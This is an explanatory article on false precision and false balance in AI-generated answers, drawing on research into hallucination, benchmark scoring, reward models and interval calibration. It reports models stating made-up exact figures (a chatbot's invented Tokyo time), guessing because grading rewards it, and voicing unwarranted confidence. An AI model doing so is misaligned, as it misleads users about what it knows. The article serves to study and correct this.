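# False Precision and False Balance in AI-Generated Answers

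## What are false precision and false balance?

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence, or the speaker's own knowledge, supports. False balance means presenting positions as comparably supported when the evidence clearly favours one of them. Statisticians and engineers have long warned against false precision, and critics of journalism made false balance a familiar complaint during debates about climate coverage. Both also occur in answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

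False precision and false balance belong together because readers draw conclusions from an answer's form as well as its words. A reader who sees "35.00%" assumes that somebody measured to the hundredth of a percent, and one who sees equally long paragraphs for and against a claim assumes that informed people are about evenly divided. These assumptions aren't stated in the text, so a fact-checker working sentence by sentence may find nothing to correct.

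### Digits the evidence cannot carry

Suppose a town council wants to know how many residents would use a night bus. It asks 20 randomly chosen residents, and seven say yes. The council then reports that 35.00% of residents would use it.

That figure is exactly right for the 20 people surveyed but far too precise for the whole town. A sample of 20 can only give results in steps of five percentage points, and a different 20 people could easily have given a different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true share in at least 95% of repeated surveys. For seven out of 20, the interval runs from about 15% to 59%. If the true share were at the lower end, seven or more people would say yes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, seven or fewer would say yes equally rarely. So the council's evidence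 is consistent with a town where one resident in six wants the bus or one where more than half do.

By convention, scientists and engineers treat the last digit of a figure as meaningful unless a margin of error is given. So "35%" means between 34.5% and 35.5%, and "35.00%" means between 34.995% and 35.005%. To estimate a share near 35% to within one percentage point either way, the council would need a random sample of roughly 8,700 people. To justify two decimal places, it would need about 350 million. The council could have reported its result as "seven of the 20 people we asked."

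Surplus digits often come from arithmetic. If a speedometer accurate to one mile per hour shows 60, a calculator converts this to 96.56064 kilometres per hour, but the five decimals come from the conversion factor, and 97 would be about right. In an old joke, a museum guide says a dinosaur is 100,000,005 years old because it was 100 million years old when he started the job five years ago. Keeping extra digits in the middle of a calculation is good practice, since rounding early adds errors, but they become a problem when they are left in the result given to the reader. "False precision" is also used more loosely for exact numbers attached to things that nobody could measure, as in "90% of the difficulty in writing is getting started".

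False precision differs from plain error and from fabrication, though one answer can have more than one of these faults. If a full count later shows that 36% of residents want the bus, the council's figure was off by only one point but was still falsely precise. An answer that says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1898 is a plain error, because the tower opened in 1889. It isn't falsely precise, since the records support an exact year. If the council never held a survey, even "about a third" is a fabrication.

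The repairs differ too. Correcting the year fixes the Eiffel Tower answer, but an invented survey has to be withdrawn. False precision usually needs a change of granularity, which is how specific an answer is (whether it gives a day, a year or a decade, for example). Someone who knows only that a minor painter was born in the 1840s can say so. If they said "12 May 1843", they might be correct, but they would have no grounds for the exact date.

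### Equal space for unequal evidence

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether human activity is warming the climate, and it gives 100 words to scientists who think so and 100 words to sceptics. Even if it reports each side accurately, the equal space suggests that scientists are evenly split. The encyclopedia entry *Media Influences* describes a 2004 study in *Science* that reviewed 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 and found none that explicitly disagreed with the consensus on human-caused warming. Some of those papers may have taken no position, so counting all 928 as agreeing would overstate the consensus, but the papers were still far from evenly split.

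The best-known measurement of this fault comes from newspapers. Under the norm of balance, reporters in the United States are expected to give the legitimate spokespeople on each side of a dispute roughly equal attention. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how the norm affected coverage of global warming in four leading papers: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Excluding editorials and letters, they found 3,543 news articles from 1988 to 2002 and took every sixth one from a random starting point, for a sample of 636.

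Of these, 340 bore on whether humans contribute to the warming. The paper's percentages translate into the following counts:

| How the article treated the human contribution | Articles | Share of 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 179 | 52.65% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on human causes | 120 | 35.29% |
| Both sides, with emphasis on doubt | 21 | 6.18% |
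| Human causes only | 20 | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the 120 articles that told both sides but stressed human causes matched the science most closely. They compared the articles with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

The headline figure of 52.65% is a share of the 340 articles, not of all 636, and it is a small case of false precision. If we treat the 340 as a simple random sample, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 58%, so the data do not quite establish the paper's claim that balanced accounts made up a majority of the coverage. It is enough to say that about half of the relevant articles presented a question as evenly divided when the IPCC reported strong agreement on it.

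In 1988 and 1989 the coverage mostly followed the scientists. From 1990 on, the gap between press and science was statistically significant in every year of the study, even as the IPCC grew more confident. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the shift to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who had become good at getting quoted. An industry plan leaked to the press in 1998 proposed to measure its success partly by the number of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The practice of balanced reporting made it easy for such a campaign to get coverage. Boykoff and Boykoff cite an earlier explanation that reporters went along because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim, and so quotes both sides instead.

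The study's second finding is less safe to rely on than its figure for the 340 articles. Of 367 articles about what to do about warming, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to options that ranged from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. The paper counts this as the same fault, on the ground that scientists generally agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory action. A blog post, Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), accepts the finding about the science but objects that the paper conflates the science with what people ought to do about it. The objection seems right, because how much to spend now to avoid harm later depends partly on how one weighs costs against risks. A consensus among climate scientists doesn't settle that in the way it settles whether carbon dioxide traps heat.

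*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) sorts biased sentences into 38 types, one of which is false balance. The paper traces false balance to a decent motive, the wish to show both sides and let the audience decide. That approach works for opinions and interpretations, where no answer is objectively correct, but it fails for facts that anyone can check. In this scheme, a sentence can be biased even if the writer didn't intend it, so the scheme can also be applied to text written by a machine.

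One of their criteria fits less well. It requires that a reader can recognise each type of bias from a single sentence or paragraph, without outside sources. This is hard with false balance, because an even split is a fault only if the evidence is uneven, and the evidence is outside the text. It is also hard to judge "35.00%" from the text alone, because that figure would be appropriate if it came from a complete register of residents.

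### The fallacy of the middle

A fallacy closely related to false balance goes further and concludes that the truth must lie somewhere between the two sides. Logicians call this the argument to moderation, or *argumentum ad temperantiam*. *Argument to Moderation*, on the reference site Logically Fallacious, describes its form as one person saying A, another saying Z, and the conclusion that something around M must be correct. In the site's example, a seller asks $20,000 for a car worth about that much, the buyer offers $1, and they "compromise" on $10,000.

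The reasoning fails because the midpoint depends only on the two bids, not on anything about the car. If the seller had opened at $40,000, the midpoint would have been near the true value by luck. Anyone who expects the other party to split the difference has a reason to start from an extreme position.

One popular name for the mistake, the golden mean fallacy, recalls Aristotle, who described virtues of character as means between excess and deficiency. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and recklessness. His doctrine is about how to live, and it doesn't justify averaging two people's testimony. Goethe gives a better account of the middle ground in *Maxims and Reflections*. When two masters of the same art differ, he wrote, "in all likelihood the insoluble problem lies midway between them".

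An invented compromise is a middle position or averaged figure that no source holds and no argument supports. A middle figure can be a good estimate, provided there is an argument for it. The opposite shortcut is the silent choice, in which an answer adopts one of several conflicting claims without telling the reader about the conflict. A labelled synthesis differs from both because its author marks the combined estimate or position as their own and states its inputs, method and spread.

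### Four kinds of disagreement

Whether such an argument exists depends on what the sources disagree about. For example, reports may conflict after a river floods a town.

Sources can disagree because of measurement error. Suppose the fire service counts 41 dead and the hospital counts 44. Both tried to count the same deaths, and one or both missed a body or entered a name twice. Combining the two counts can make sense here, particularly if the errors are independent and neither source consistently counts too high or too low. Comparing the lists of names is better.

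Sources can disagree because they define the same term differently. Suppose a ministry reports 41 deaths from a flood and a university team reports 68. The ministry counted people who drowned, while the team also counted those who died in the following month because the flood had cut them off from treatment. Both figures may be correct, but their average, 54.5, fits neither definition. A good answer gives both figures and says what each includes. Researchers who pool many studies watch for heterogeneity, which is disagreement between studies beyond what chance error in each would produce. It can suggest that the studies measured different things or different people.

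**Incompatible factual claims.** The operator of a dam says the gates stayed shut until midnight. Villagers downstream say they opened at nine in the evening. At least one account is false, and an answer of "around half past ten" would give a time that no witness reported. Only evidence can settle the conflict, such as the gate's log or the water level at the next bridge. If the log shows nine o'clock, still treating the two accounts as equally credible is false balance. If there is no such evidence, the answer should say that the conflict is unresolved.

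**Differing values.** Some residents want to rebuild in the same place, and others want to move the town uphill. They may agree on every figure about cost and risk and still disagree because they place different weight on safety and staying put. An answer should present both views fairly here. Declaring one of them proven would be the reverse of false balance, because it would present an open question as settled.

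Real disputes tend to mix questions of fact with questions about what to do. The argument over rebuilding will include claims about how often the river floods, and the evidence on those claims can strongly favor one side even if the choice itself is open. An answer may then have to be firm about the flooding and even-handed about whether to rebuild.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or part of a word is to come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. It produces digits the same way, so a number in the answer need not be based on a measurement.

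The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust those numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever came next in the text. The model acquires most of its grammar and general knowledge at this stage. In preference training, which comes afterwards, human or automated raters compare answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind the raters prefer. If raters prefer crisp figures or diplomatic summaries, the model will tend to produce more of them, whether or not the evidence justifies them.

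Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which a search system finds documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then use facts that were missing from its training text, but it may also have to write its answer from documents that contradict each other.

Researchers judge whether a model's expressed certainty deserves trust by looking at calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often its statements prove true. When a well-calibrated model makes statements with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. For ranges, researchers look at coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives 90% ranges for 100 quantities and only 60 of them contain the true value, the ranges are too narrow. This is also false precision, even though the model never gave a single exact figure. Good coverage alone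 is easy to achieve, because a very wide range, such as zero to a trillion, will contain almost any value.

A model can also decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Abstaining avoids a false figure, but it can also withhold useful information. A model that knows only the painter's decade could still give the decade. A model that abstained on every question would never make an error, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

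## Why does a model give an exact figure when it knows only a rough one?

In October 2024 a user asked a commercial chatbot what time it was in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, the chatbot apologised and agreed that it shouldn't have given a specific time. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces the exchange without naming the model.

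A program without a clock can't know the time in Tokyo to the minute, or even to the hour. It could have said that Tokyo is nine hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time all year, so the user could work out the time. Instead it gave an exact time, which had about one chance in 1,440 of being right, and admitted that it didn't know only after it was challenged. One exchange doesn't show how common this is.

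Models give overly exact figures partly because of how developers train and test them, and partly because of how people ask questions. Mathematical proofs support some of the proposed causes, while others are only plausible.

### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday in day-month form, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

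Kalai and colleagues start from an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability and we can count those above some cut-off as true. Suppose we test the model on a mixture of truths and random errors in equal parts. If it sorts them badly, it has given too much probability to falsehoods or too little to truths, and either way it will produce falsehoods when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements it writes is at least twice its sorting error, minus two corrections. One is small when there are many more possible falsehoods than truths, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated.

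A model can learn to tell correct spelling and grammar from errors because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model can't learn from the rest of the text which of the 365 possible dates is right.

For facts like these, the paper ties a model's minimum error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, about a fifth of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. The model could say "I don't know",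 but pretraining teaches it to imitate text, and text that mentions a birthday usually gives the date.

The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, describing the error rate as "at least 20%" is a simplification that works only for very large N. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples, there is no guaranteed minimum.

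The proof also assumes that each question has a single right answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text. Real text contains mistakes and real users ask unfamiliar questions, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to cause more hallucinations. Developers can deliberately break the calibration assumption. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its probabilities would no longer match the training text. So the proof covers an idealised pretrained model and doesn't show that a finished chatbot has to make these errors.

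The theory only partly matches how models behave. It predicts few errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, and models indeed rarely get a country's capital wrong. But they are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most publications are also mentioned several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store such facts than a database.

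The theorem is about wrong answers, but pretraining could plausibly explain overly exact ones too. Suppose a model has learned only that someone was born in autumn. It may spread its probability over about 90 dates. To answer with a date, it has to pick one, so the reader sees "30 September" and can't tell that dozens of other dates were about as likely. "Sometime in autumn" would be a better answer, but people rarely write birthdays that way, so the model gives that phrase a low probability as well.

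### A guess scores better than a blank

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

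Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that popular leaderboards use. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some made-up information.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much this grading can hide. The last column of the table below shows what each model would have scored with three points deducted for every error.

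| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |

By the usual score o4-mini is slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The same incentive discourages rough answers. Kalai and colleagues mention students who bluff with "September 30" instead of writing "Sometime in autumn", but they don't quantify the choice. Suppose a benchmark asks for an engineer's date of birth, and a model can reliably give the correct year, 1879, but its best guess at the day has only a 2% chance of being right. If the grader accepts only the exact date, "1879" scores zero and the full date scores 0.02 on average. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses would score about 20 points and give about 980 false dates, while a model that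 gives only the year would score zero despite being right every time.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with probability p of being right then earns an average of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points. That is a gain of 0.2 points at 80% confidence, zero at 75%, and a loss of 0.6 at 60%. So a model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same rule as a reward during training and suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require about 99% confidence.

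This rule would stop the model from guessing the engineer's birthday, since the guess now loses 2.92 points on average. But it gives the model no reason to answer "1879". A strict grader would count the year as an error and a lenient one as an abstention, so the year could at best tie with "I don't know". Partial credit for the year would help, as long as a full date with the wrong day didn't earn it too. Otherwise the full date would get the same credit plus a 2% chance of more. Kalai and colleagues do say that a model should give the most useful answer in which it is at least t confident, which here would be the year. Some researchers train models to give such coarser answers.

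It is less certain that grading leads developers to build models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, includes a relevant experiment with four leading models from late 2025. As a simple safeguard, each model answered every question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that errors fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. Accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, because the safeguard discarded some correct answers. It lowered accuracy for the other three models as well, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved every model's score.

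The models also guessed too much when they were told the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

None of this measures how developers use benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that scores guide the choice of training data and methods. But developers can evidently resist the incentive to maximize scores, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it declined about half of the SimpleQA questions and scored two points below an older model.

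### Raters who like a confident answer

DeVilling mostly blames preference training. In his account, raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound sure regardless of what they know. He argues this from how the training works and from earlier research, but he didn't measure raters' preferences himself.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to score answers in place of people. Every reward model tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it expressed doubt, the opposite of what a good reward model should do. The reward models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer expressed uncertainty. A chatbot trained on such scores would score higher by dropping "I think", even when it was wrong.

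Some developers deliberately discourage hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images and allows each description a certain number of uncertain phrases, depending on its length. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to about 61% of its original value. This is meant to stop the model from getting a high score from the automated judge by hedging everything. The concern is reasonable, but the formula only counts uncertain phrases, and a description of a blurry picture may need more of them than a description of a sharp one.

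Preference data doesn't always penalise uncertainty. A scoring guide in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 point out of 5 to a confident answer that is entirely wrong and 3 points to "I don't know". However, it also gives 3 points to a confident answer with minor errors. If a rater saw the wrong day in the right year as a minor error, a made-up birthday would score as well as "I don't know".

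The evidence about human raters is weaker. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewards a model for words such as "certainly" and "definitely" to imitate a human preference for confident answers. The evidence for that preference comes from earlier research, and the paper doesn't test it again.

All of this concerns confident wording, not exactness. "He was certainly born in the 1840s" is confident but coarse, while "perhaps 12 May 1843" is hesitant but exact. Raters may well prefer exact dates, since they suggest that someone checked, but these experiments didn't test that.

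Confident wording makes an exact figure more misleading. DeVilling points out that this can happen even when a model is perfectly calibrated. If the model is 70% confident but every reply reads "The answer is X", the user can't tell that three in ten are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%), but 40.2% of their unhedged answers were still wrong.

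### Questions that leave no room for a rough answer

The user's request can also push a model towards an exact figure. A table with a column headed "Year founded" has no obvious place for "between 1880 and 1895", and "just give me a number" rules out a range. The request for Kalai's birthday specified a day-month format, which left no room for "autumn". It did let the model decline, but DeepSeek-V3 gave a date anyway.

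Such formats plausibly produce false precision, though a proper test would ask the same questions with and without room for a range. A related experiment shows that models don't always decline to answer when given the option. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them that they could answer "NA" for unknown ones. The models still assigned the nonexistent species to a category in about a third of replies, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

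Sometimes a request leaves out something the answer depends on, as when someone asks how tall "the tower" is without saying which one. If the model just gives a height, it has assumed a particular tower without saying so. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions with missing context, and only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned what was missing. About half of the 471 answers were wrong.

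A request can also supply a false or unsupported figure. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested what happens when a question includes an invented fact that the model can calculate with. He took school mathematics problems and added to each one an invented premise and a question that couldn't be answered from the problem. In one version the premise was useless for calculation, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". In the other it supplied a number, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3".

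When given the useless premise, one model replied that it couldn't determine the total in dollars because the problem contained no financial information. When given the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that nothing in the problem supported that price.

Madiraju tested four fairly small models on 150 items per condition. The table gives the results for premises about a person in the problem. A response could count in both categories, because some responses contained a statement that the question was unanswerable, followed by an answer.

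| Model | Said it was unanswerable: useless premise | Said it was unanswerable: invented number | Gave an answer: useless premise | Gave an answer: invented number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Madiraju also tried premises about people who weren't in the problem. Across both sets, a usable number made the models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to object and 9 to 37 points more likely to answer. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

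But an answer of $42 isn't necessarily a mistake. Madiraju acknowledges that when someone says "given that each costs $3", it is normal to accept the price and do the sum. He never told the models to reject unsupported premises, so the experiment shows that a usable number makes a model less likely to point out a gap, not that models fail to check when asked. He also classified the responses by matching phrases and reviewed only 40 by hand. That review exposed a flaw in his rule for spotting answers, and correcting it made the effect larger. Larger models may behave differently, since the difference in objections was smaller in the bigger model of each family, though it didn't disappear.

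Two other results are harder to explain as politeness towards the user. In tests on encyclopedia passages, models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before a figure that appeared only in the question. When Madiraju changed a number partway through a worked solution so that it contradicted the problem, Gemma-4-E2B flagged the error only 34% of the time.

Automated raters can also miss invented facts. Madiraju had the same four models judge worked solutions that contained a made-up supporting fact. The strictest model rejected 29% of them, and the most lenient rejected less than 1%. If developers used judges like these in preference training, most answers with such made-up facts would not be penalized.

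### Guesses, indifference or errors

People disagree about what to call these answers, and the name affects which remedy seems right. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls them "shameless guesses". According to *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace blog, he reasons that training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, so a model guesses, as a student would in an exam.

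One reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that the exam comparison doesn't describe pretraining. At that stage developers score the probability the model gave to the actual next word, not a single guess, so a model that put everything on one wrong date would score very badly. The objection is correct, so the comparison fits benchmarks and later training better than it fits pretraining.

Other commenters preferred "confabulation", a term from psychology for filling gaps in memory with false details without intending to deceive. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that a model lacks the knowledge to support and that are arbitrary or change when someone repeats the question. This suggests that repeating a question could help distinguish guesses from learned errors. A model that has learned something false should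 tend to repeat the same wrong answer, while one that is guessing should give different answers.

The double-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried works on this principle. Judging by their published scores, it removed about two-thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about a third of those made by Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the errors were therefore unstable, as guesses would be. Those that remained may be falsehoods the model learned, or guesses that happened to come out the same twice.

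DeVilling uses a harsher term, "bullshit", which he borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care what is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. DeVilling means that preference training rewards answers for pleasing people and that truth plays no part in the reward. He doesn't claim that models have intentions.

That goes too far as a description of training in general, because truth clearly affects the score under the guide that gives a confident falsehood 1 point out of 5. But reward models that score a flat falsehood above a hedged one do support a narrower version of his claim, that training can reward a confident manner even when the content is wrong.

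Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors that persist because of poor incentives. On their account, guessing improves a model's score because most benchmarks reward only correct answers. Giving more points for correct answers wouldn't help, because a guess might earn them. Wrong answers have to be penalized. DeVilling proposes rewarding confidence only when evidence justifies it, which would also discourage guessing but would require raters to check the evidence behind an answer.

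One transcript isn't enough to tell whether the model guessed 3:47 PM or had learned to favour that time as a typical reply. If someone had asked the same model ten times within a minute and received ten different times, "guess" would be a fair word. If it had answered 3:47 every time, a learned preference might be a better explanation.

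## How far can a model's figures and percentages be trusted?

A model can give its uncertainty about a figure as a range, such as "between 40 and 60", or as a percentage, such as "90% sure". Researchers test the ranges for coverage, which is how often they contain the true value, and the percentages for calibration, which is how closely they match the share of answers that are correct. Both tests need a few hundred answers, because even a good 90% range misses the true value about one time in ten.

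### Ranges that miss too often

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical forecasting questions. For each question, the models had to give a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. One question was how far the world's silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025 (the answer was 117.6 million ounces). The questions came from news articles about events between September 2025 and January 2026, after all the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search an archive of about 320,000 earlier news articles before answering.

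No model came close to 90% coverage. The table shows eight of the eleven.

| Model | 90% ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of up to three points, so the shortfall is real but the order of the top few models is uncertain. The test may also slightly overstate how well the models perform. One of its example questions is about the yearly sum rich countries agreed to give poorer ones for climate action by 2035, which they had already settled at a United Nations summit in November 2024.

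Coverage was lowest for large quantities. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. When it was over 100,000, most fell below 65% and several below 50%. Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions where a model searched once to 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra searches are a sign of a hard question and not the cause of the misses, which seems right. Still, seeing a chatbot run many searches isn't a reason to trust its range more.

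Scoring coverage alone would reward very wide ranges, so the benchmark also uses a score, where lower is better, that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing the true value. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end. If the true value is 65, a range of 40 to 60 scores 20 for its width plus 20 × 5 for the miss, or 120, while a range of 30 to 70 scores 40. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms so that questions about billions don't dominate the results. By this score, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than GPT-5.4, even though fewer of its ranges contained the true value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a worse combination of wide ranges and frequent misses.

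Misses like Sonnet 4.5's suggest that a range is in the wrong place, but in other tests the main problem was that the ranges were too narrow. *CausalDS* (2026) asked twelve models to analyse data and give a 95% range for the size of an effect. In 72% of the misses, the range was centred in roughly the right place but too narrow.

The worst results come from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which asked models for 95% ranges for population statistics, including how common certain health conditions are. Every model's ranges contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. GPT-5.2 did better than a smaller model in the same family, but its ranges did so only 20.0% of the time.

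It isn't clear that letting a model reason for longer helps. In that experiment, more reasoning effort produced wider ranges but no significant gain in coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found that going from low to high effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1's rose from 77% to 78% and then fell to 76%.

Users rarely specify a confidence level when they ask for a range. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the level out of their instructions, the ranges contained the true value 68% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without a stated level, these ranges can't be called too narrow, but a reader who assumed they were nearly certain to contain the true value would be wrong about one time in three.

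### Asking for more certainty

A 99% range should be much wider than a 90% range for the same quantity. Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The ranges widened as the level rose, but too little, and the shortfall was larger at higher levels.

In an earlier test, asking a model for a higher confidence level barely changed how often its ranges contained the truth. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used 500 estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer only has to be the right power of ten (for the pennies, 10 to the 13th). Across several models, 99% ranges contained the truth about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. The commercial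 models tested were small, cheap ones that developers have since replaced, so the 65% figure may not hold for current models.

Epstein and colleagues also built ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to different powers of ten as the next piece of text. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, so the model's internal probabilities were spread more widely than the ranges it wrote.

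They propose a theory called the perception tunnel to explain this. It assumes that a model has a full spread of plausible values, but in each attempt uses only a random slice of it and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a "90%" range covers 90% of 65%, or about 59% of the full spread. A "99%" range covers 64%, and no range can cover more than 65%, whatever confidence level is requested. This fits the flat results fairly well. But a model that ignored the requested level and gave much the same range every time would also produce flat results, so the coverage figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

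Because the ranges err consistently, researchers can correct them afterwards. Epstein and colleagues took questions with known answers and measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range. They then widened every new range by an amount that would have made the old ranges include 99% of the answers. This method, called conformal prediction, brought coverage close to the target, and it did the same for most of the models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. It requires a set of similar questions with known answers, which someone asking a chatbot a single question doesn't have. It also adds no information about the answer, since it only adjusts the width of the range.

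### "95% sure"

A different problem with percentages is that models use very few distinct values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model had to state its confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Answers right | Favourite value | How often it gave that value | Share of its three favourites | Different values used |
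|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 76% | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 72% | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites Xiong and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and usually a multiple of five.

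The values the models gave most often were also too high. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95, it was right 85% of the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100, which the instructions defined as absolute certainty, it was right 79% of the time. Averaged over all answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 8 points for GPT-5.2 to 17 for Qwen3-30B.

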